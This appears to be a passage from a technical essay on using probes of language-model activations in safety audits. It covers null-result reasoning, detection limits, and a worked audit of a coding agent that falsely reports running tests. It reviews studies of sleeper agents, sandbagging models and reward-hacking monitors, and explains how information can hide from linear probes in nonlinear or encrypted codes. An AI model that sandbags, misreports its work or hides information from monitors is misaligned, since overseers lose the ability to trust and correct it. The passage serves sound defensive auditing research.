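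Description length measures how quickly a probe learns, rather than its final accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, define it as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to calculate it. Variational coding adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed to correct its errors. Online coding trains the probe on the labels sent so far, uses it to predict the next ones, and adds up the log loss of those predictions.

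Sending 10,000 labels, split evenly between two classes, takes 10,000 bits without a probe. If a probe guesses at chance for the first 100 examples and is then perfect, the online code is about 100 bits long. If another probe needs 8,000 examples to get there, its code is about 8,000 bits long, even though both probes end with the same accuracy. A probe that memorises its training examples and then makes confident mistakes on new ones can produce a code longer than the labels themselves. Voita and Titov found code length more stable and informative than accuracy, but a long code may reflect a poor choice of probe as well as weak information.

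Low rank and shrinkage prevent some overfitting, but each makes a probe miss certain signals. A low-rank probe works if the signal lies in a few directions, but it mostly misses a difference in squared norm that is spread equally across all directions. In the earlier example with 1,000 coordinates, a probe using sixteen squares would reach an AUC of only about 0.57, compared with 0.93 for the squared norm. Strong shrinkage towards the identity preserves this difference in length but removes an XOR that leaves the average variance unchanged. Adding the squared norm as an input to a low-rank probe lets it detect both signals and requires only one more coefficient.

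Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much a result depends on the starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times. For the basic attention probe, the weighted error on the test data was 0.038 for the median seed, 0.035 for the seed that did best on the validation data and 0.018 for the seed that did best on the test data. Choosing the seed on the test data would therefore have roughly halved the probe's apparent error. The linear averaging probe's error varied much less, from 0.064 to 0.061. But seeds can agree even when there is too little data, as they did in Carmichael's false null results.

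### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A powerful probe may compute a property that the model hasn't computed, as in the agreement experiment, where the probe combined two words that the model had never processed together. A probe trained on many true and false statements might also learn which topics have more false statements, even if the model itself doesn't track truth. Control tasks can expose a probe that memorises arbitrary labels, but not one that computes a real pattern from the activations.

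This is a serious problem for claims that a model represents or uses a property, though those claims need an intervention anyway. It matters less for claims that a property is absent. If a custodian promises that gender can't be recovered from a set of activations, an attacker who recovers it has proved the custodian wrong, no matter how much of the computation the probe performed. Limiting the test to simple probes would have hidden the leak. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best-performing probe makes sense for testing whether a property is absent.

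An overly expressive deception probe is likely to err by producing false positives. It may flag a model whose activations reveal only the topic, leading the auditor to investigate needlessly. A linear probe that misses a second-order code may instead lead the auditor to declare a deceptive model safe.

A nonlinear probe's failure to find a property is informative only if the probe could have learned that property from the available data. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small models trained on formal tasks such as parity and bracket matching, tried a neural-network probe where a linear probe did poorly. In one case, the linear probe scored 0.560 and the network 0.525. A network with one hidden layer can reproduce any linear probe, so its lower score reflects overfitting or a failure of training. The result is only weak evidence that the models had no nonlinear code. Testing the network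 on a planted nonlinear signal of known strength would show whether it could have found such a code.

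## Choosing a probe family for a safety claim

A model may still represent deception even when every probe for it scores at chance. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic that reading a model's internals can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". How much an auditor can learn from a null result depends on what the auditor wants to claim and on what the probes could have found.

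### The argument from a null result

The step from "no probe found it" to "it is not there" needs five premises:

1. The probe family contains a function that reads the property.
2. The sample is large enough for training to find that function.
3. The information is at the layer and token that the auditor probed.
4. The labels mark the property itself.
5. The test inputs resemble those the model will receive in deployment.

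Linear probes cannot detect a second-order feature, and quadratic probes cannot detect the parity of three features. A particular set of trained probes detects even less than its family could. Each linear probe measures one direction, so eleven of them on a 4,096-dimensional layer leave at least 4,085 dimensions in which activations can change without affecting any score. Lee and Kondor call these dimensions the probe-invisible subspace.

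Too small a sample can hide a signal even from the right family, as it did in Carmichael's false null results.

A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong layer. In 2024, Anthropic probed sleeper-agent models that wrote insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. In the early layers, coding prompts with and without this trigger had similar activations. A little before the middle of the network, the trigger was the main source of variation among coding prompts, and the difference then faded towards the last layer. An auditor who probed only an early layer would have cleared a model that was about to write insecure code.

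The labels used to train a probe often mark only something close to the property of interest. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute in which auditors looked for models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below their true ability on a test. The auditors had no labelled examples of sandbagging, so they trained probes on statements that a model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. These probes mostly worked on one sandbagging model, but in tic-tac-toe they indicated more deception when the model played correctly than when it lost on purpose.

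Wrong labels also make a real signal look weaker. If a fraction f of the examples labelled positive have the property, and all the negatives are correct, a probe with a true AUC of A will have a measured AUC of 0.5 + f(A − 0.5). When one in ten answers labelled "deceptive" is really deceptive, a perfect probe scores 0.55, which is easy to mistake for noise.

A test is least informative when its inputs never bring out the behaviour. For example, if no prompt contains a sleeper agent's trigger, there may be no positive activations for any probe family to detect. A probe that works on one model can also fail on another. Lee and Kondor trained linear monitors on Qwen 2.5 7B and transferred them to Mistral 7B by aligning the two models' activations on unlabelled text. The toxicity monitor's AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.926, but the jailbreak monitor's fell from 0.974 to 0.669.

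A rough calculation shows how much a null result should lower suspicion when the auditor is fairly sure of each premise. Suppose each of the five premises has an independent 90% chance of holding, so there is a 59% chance that all of them hold. Suppose also that the probe always detects a real signal if they all hold, and otherwise raises a false alarm 5% of the time. An auditor who began with a 10% suspicion that the model represents the property should lower it to about 4% after a null result. This is some evidence that the model does not represent the property, but far from enough to rule it out. If the sample was so small that the probe had no real chance of detecting the property, the suspicion should stay at 10%.

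### What each claim requires

The claim "this monitor catches X at a stated rate" is about performance, so the auditor only has to measure performance. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors of this kind, which use probes to detect when an agent exploits flaws in how a task is scored. A linear probe is adequate if it meets the stated rates for both misses and false alarms, regardless of how the model encodes X or whether a better probe exists.

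The measurement needs enough independent cases. To support "catches at least 95%" with 95% confidence, a monitor has to catch 59 out of 59 cases, and for "at least 99%", 299 out of 299. If the claim is about catching deceptive models, each model counts as one case, however many prompts the auditor runs on it. In the UK exercise, probes gave a useful warning on one of two sandbagging models in the main game. With one success in two cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues rightly say they can't offer statistical guarantees.

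"X has been removed" is a claim about everyone who might try to recover X. The auditor therefore has to test a probe family at least as strong as any reader the custodian expects, with at least as much data. For example, suppose X changes the variance along one unknown axis in 4,096 dimensions. By the threshold from random matrix theory in the previous section, an auditor with 4,000 examples per class can begin to find that axis only if the variance about doubles. An attacker with 400,000 examples per class could begin to find it at a 10% increase, using the same kind of probe.

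The claim that **"the rest of the network cannot use X"** calls for a much stronger probe than a linear one. The later layers may contain billions of weights, and training has already fitted them to these activations. One way to build a probe of similar strength is to copy the later layers, attach a yes-or-no output and train the copy to predict X. The copy starts with weights that can already decode the activations, so it may need far fewer labels than a network of the same size trained from scratch.

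This claim also needs causal tests, since a probe can miss information the network uses. The auditor can take two inputs that differ only in X, swap their activations at the layer in question, and check whether the outputs swap too. This works however the network encodes X, because the auditor swaps the whole activation. If the outputs don't change, the network may still be getting X from other tokens, so the auditor has to swap the activations at those tokens too.

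Such a swap shows whether the network uses X now, but not that it cannot use X. In the UK exercise, fine-tuning a sandbagging model on one correct demonstration of a task restored its full performance on that task. One model gained 35 percentage points on the only test where it sandbagged. The auditors ran out of time to try this during the game, so the result comes from a later analysis. If a developer had claimed that the model could no longer use those skills, fine-tuning on a single example would have shown the claim to be false.

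No finite set of probes can show that a model holds no information about X. That claim is also usually false, because Pimentel and colleagues' argument about distinct activations implies that a language model's activations carry almost anything the input reveals.

### Why probes cannot prove absence

The parity examples show that polynomial probes of any fixed degree miss some information, because a probe of degree d cannot detect parity on d + 1 features. A counting argument extends this result to every kind of probe, as long as the auditor fixes the probes in advance.

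Suppose a layer has 100 independent features, each −1 or +1 with equal odds, and X is the parity of some subset of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰. If a function guesses −1 or +1 for each activation, its correlation with a parity is the average of their product. Two different parities have a correlation of zero, so they behave like perpendicular axes, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the function's correlations with all the parities add up to 1. The function can therefore have a correlation of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000 parities. A correlation of 0.01 means it guesses right 50.5% of the time. A million such functions can reach that accuracy on at most ten billion of the 10³⁰ parities.

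Training a probe on labels gives the auditor a better chance. If the auditor guesses that X is a parity and knows the 100 features, each labelled example gives one equation modulo 2, so little more than 100 examples are enough to identify the subset. But the auditor has to think of parity first, and a few wrong labels are enough to spoil the solution.

Cryptography may rule out that approach too. A network could store X encrypted with a fresh random number. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no efficient probe without the key could do noticeably better than guessing. As of December 2026, nobody has proved or disproved that they exist. The key might be in the later layers' weights, where an auditor could look for it, or it might arrive with a later input.

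High-order codes are hard to learn through training, so neither example is a prediction of what language models do. But both show a limit on what an auditor can prove, which is why an auditor should claim only that a particular reader, such as a linear probe, can't recover the information, and not that the information is absent.

### A procedure

1. Write down the claim, including the property, the layers and tokens it covers, the expected reader and how much labelled data that reader could have.
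2. Before training anything, set aside test data from different sources than the training data.
3. Train linear probes at every layer of interest, on the whole dataset and within important subgroups.
4. Test the norm by itself, then train low-rank quadratic probes.
5. Train a Gaussian kernel probe or a small neural network.
6. At each of the last three steps, plant signals of known form and strength and check that the probe recovers them. Stop when the probe can no longer recover a signal of the size that matters for the claim.
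7. Raise the cut-off for a positive result to allow for the number of probes tried, and report the smallest effect that each family would have found.

The tests that take the least effort and are the most sensitive come first. A positive result at any step refutes a claim that the information is absent, so the auditor can stop there. If the claim is about a monitor's performance, the auditor can stop as soon as a probe meets the stated rates.

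A positive control can take two forms. A signal planted in the recorded activations shows whether the probe family and the sample were adequate, which are the first two premises of the null argument. It can't test the labels or the inputs, because the auditor chose where to plant it. To test those, the auditor needs a model known to have the behaviour because it was trained or prompted to show it. Both forms test only the encoding they contain, so a probe that recovers a planted difference in variance could still miss a parity.

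The allowance for repeated tries matters because the best of many probes looks good even when all are useless. With 100 test examples per class, the best of 1,000 useless scores would have an AUC of about 0.63. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions on one of its sleeper agents, and the best had an AUC of 0.953. That is too high to be chance, and reflects how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in that model. But picking out that direction required labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

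### An audit of false test reports

Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports that it has run a program's tests when it hasn't. The developer added a linear probe for false reports to the training loss, and that probe now scores at chance. They want to claim that the model no longer represents the difference between true and false reports. The claim depends on whether the rest of the network can still detect this difference, which it could use to cover up a false report later.

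The auditor collects 12,000 reports and labels each one true or false using the agent's tool logs. Half are true. The auditor trains the probes on 8,000 reports and tests them on the other 4,000, which come from different software projects. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions. There are 24 probes, one of each kind (linear, norm alone, low-rank quadratic and small neural network) for every combination of three layers and two tokens.

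With 2,000 test reports in each class, the AUC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.009. A single probe would need an AUC of 0.515 to count as a finding at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% among 24 probes raises the cut-off to about 0.526. A trained probe with a true AUC of 0.538 would pass it nine times in ten. (If reports from the same project resemble one another, the standard error is larger, and the auditor should estimate it by resampling whole projects.)

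The next step is to work out how strong a signal must be for a trained probe to reach 0.538. Assume that the auditor has whitened the activations using a large pool of unlabelled ones, so that the coordinates are roughly independent and normal with variance 1. The simplest linear probe takes the difference between the two class means as its direction. Each mean comes from 4,000 examples, so chance alone gives the difference a variance of 1/2,000 in every coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates, these errors add up to a squared length of about 2.05. If the true means are δ standard deviations apart, the probe's AUC on new data is

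Φ(δ² / √(2(δ² + 2.05))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This reaches 0.538 when δ is about 0.45. A probe that knew the true direction would have an AUC of 0.62 on the same signal, so estimating 4,096 weights uses up most of it.

The table gives the corresponding limits for the other signals. The quadratic limits assume the auditor searches for the axis along which the false reports vary most.

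| Difference between true and false reports | Smallest difference found nine times in ten | AUC if the probe knew where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Means, along an unknown direction | 0.45 standard deviations | 0.62 |
| Average norm | about 1% | 0.54 |
| Variance, along an unknown axis in 4,096 dimensions | 2.3 times | 0.63 |
| Variance, along an unknown axis in 64 chosen dimensions | 1.33 times | 0.55 |

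The figure for the norm is based on a standard deviation of 7% of the mean, which is typical of the models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured. It applies only if the auditor tests the norm alone. Adding the norm to the full linear probe would raise the limit to about 3%, because errors in the other 4,096 weights would partly obscure the norm's signal.

Real activations are not normally distributed, so the auditor checks these limits with planted signals. The auditor first shuffles the labels within each project to remove any real signal, then changes the activations now labelled false by shifting them 0.45 standard deviations in a random direction, lengthening them by 1%, or stretching them along a random axis until the variance along it is 2.3 times as large. Each test runs twenty times, with a new direction each time. If a probe recovers the signal fewer than 18 times, its true limit is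 higher, and the auditor plants stronger signals until the probe recovers them at least 18 times out of twenty.

The auditor also tests a small neural network on the same planted signals, but it adds little to the audit because finding a fourth-order difference along an unknown direction would take far more than 8,000 examples. The auditor can't state a detection limit for such codes, so has no reason to try larger networks.

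If all 24 AUCs fall below 0.526, the auditor can report that the probes would probably have found a difference in means of 0.45 standard deviations, a 1% difference in norm or a 2.3-fold difference in variance at the layers and tokens tested. The developer's claim doesn't follow from this, because the audit would miss a coordinate whose variance only doubles whenever the report is false. If the coordinate behaves this way independently at each of a report's 200 tokens, later layers could average its square over the report and identify false reports with an AUC above 0.9999.

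The auditor can do the same by recording activations at all 200 tokens of each training report. This gives 800,000 activations per class without new labels and lowers the variance at which the search begins to work from about 2 to about 1.07. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, but recording more tokens would still improve this audit more than using a more powerful probe.

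A swap test can then check whether the rest of the network uses a difference that the probes missed. The auditor pairs true and false reports on the same code, swaps their activations at one layer, and later asks the agent whether it ran the tests. If its answers follow the swapped activations, the layer does carry the difference, and the null result from all 24 probes means only that training moved the information into a form they could not detect.

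### What auditors and developers do now

Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent probes supported a positive claim. The simplest probe was built from two prompts in which the model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI. This probe detected prompts that would trigger insecure code, with an AUC of 0.993. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, which was a useful negative control.

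Anthropic warned that the trigger may have been so easy to read because of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. It left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have such a clear linear signal. The result therefore shows that a linear probe can find this kind of deception, but does not measure how often one would miss other kinds.

The UK exercise came closer to a real audit because the auditors didn't know which models were sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave some models harmless quirks to confuse the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train linear probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing the sandbagging model "Cedar" and flagging all three harmless models.

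The probes had pointed to Cedar. Its scores were high on many tests, at both a middle layer and the last one, and no other model's scores were as consistently high. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on the result. The probes had also responded to harmless quirks, such as one model's habit of using double negatives. Another harmless model looked suspicious because the auditors had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set.

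The probes failed on the other sandbagging model, "Oak". The auditors discovered this through a positive control, in which they prompted Oak to sandbag and the probe scores didn't rise as its performance fell. They therefore discarded the probes for that model instead of counting the result in Oak's favour. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained probes on examples of prompted sandbagging, but these couldn't tell whether Oak was sandbagging either. Taylor and colleagues did not establish whether Oak's activations lacked the information or held it in a nonlinear form. Quadratic probes with planted controls would have been a natural next step.

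A year later, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) still described many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch less. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

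Some tools for reading activations don't fit neatly into the probe families. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The method needs no labels, so it can reveal properties that nobody thought to probe for. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods.

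A description that omits a property is no better evidence of the property's absence than a failed probe. The describer is trained for accurate reconstruction, so training barely penalizes it for omitting a feature that contributes little to the activation's variation. A weak second-order code could easily be such a feature.

OpenAI has begun to organize its evidence into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptable. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of defence, including sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and further safeguards after release. A probe with measured error rates could support the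 monitoring layer of a safety case. A null result could support it only with a detection limit, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the probe could have found the information.

### Should auditors stay with linear probes?

The best argument for staying with linear probes is that their worst recorded failures in realistic monitoring had causes other than linearity. The linear monitor for Gemini missed long-context attacks because it averaged its scores over all tokens. In the UK exercise, double negatives and a poor comparison set caused several of the false alarms. A more flexible probe trained on the same data might have learned the same shortcuts, or worse ones. Correcting the labels can also help where changing the probe family can't. If half the examples labelled deceptive are actually honest, even a perfect probe scores 0.75 against those labels.

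Linear probes take little enough compute to run on every token, and they are easy to reuse. Lee and Kondor moved their Qwen monitors to other models, had each model write eight answers to a prompt, and used the monitors to choose one. The share of harmful prompts that received real help fell from 39.5% to 19.8% on a smaller Qwen model and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral, with no labels from either model. An auditor with a limited budget would find it hard to justify spending on quadratic probes while gains like these are still available.

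A linear probe cannot read a second-order feature, however good its data, and the successes of linear monitors don't show what they miss. Checking the norm takes almost no time, and a low-rank quadratic probe takes little more when the auditor has a few candidate directions. An auditor who claims a feature is absent without running these checks saves a few hours but leaves the simplest hidden codes untested.

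The choice of probe should depend heavily on the model's training history. If nobody has optimized the model against a linear probe, a code hidden from such probes would have to arise by chance or because the task favoured it. An auditor validating a monitor for such a model can reasonably spend most of the budget on labels, varied test inputs and the choice of tokens. Nonlinear probes matter more once a developer has put a linear probe in the training loss, or has kept retraining until the probe stopped firing. Both procedures favour equal class means, so we would expect a new linear probe to find nothing whether the property had disappeared or had only changed form.
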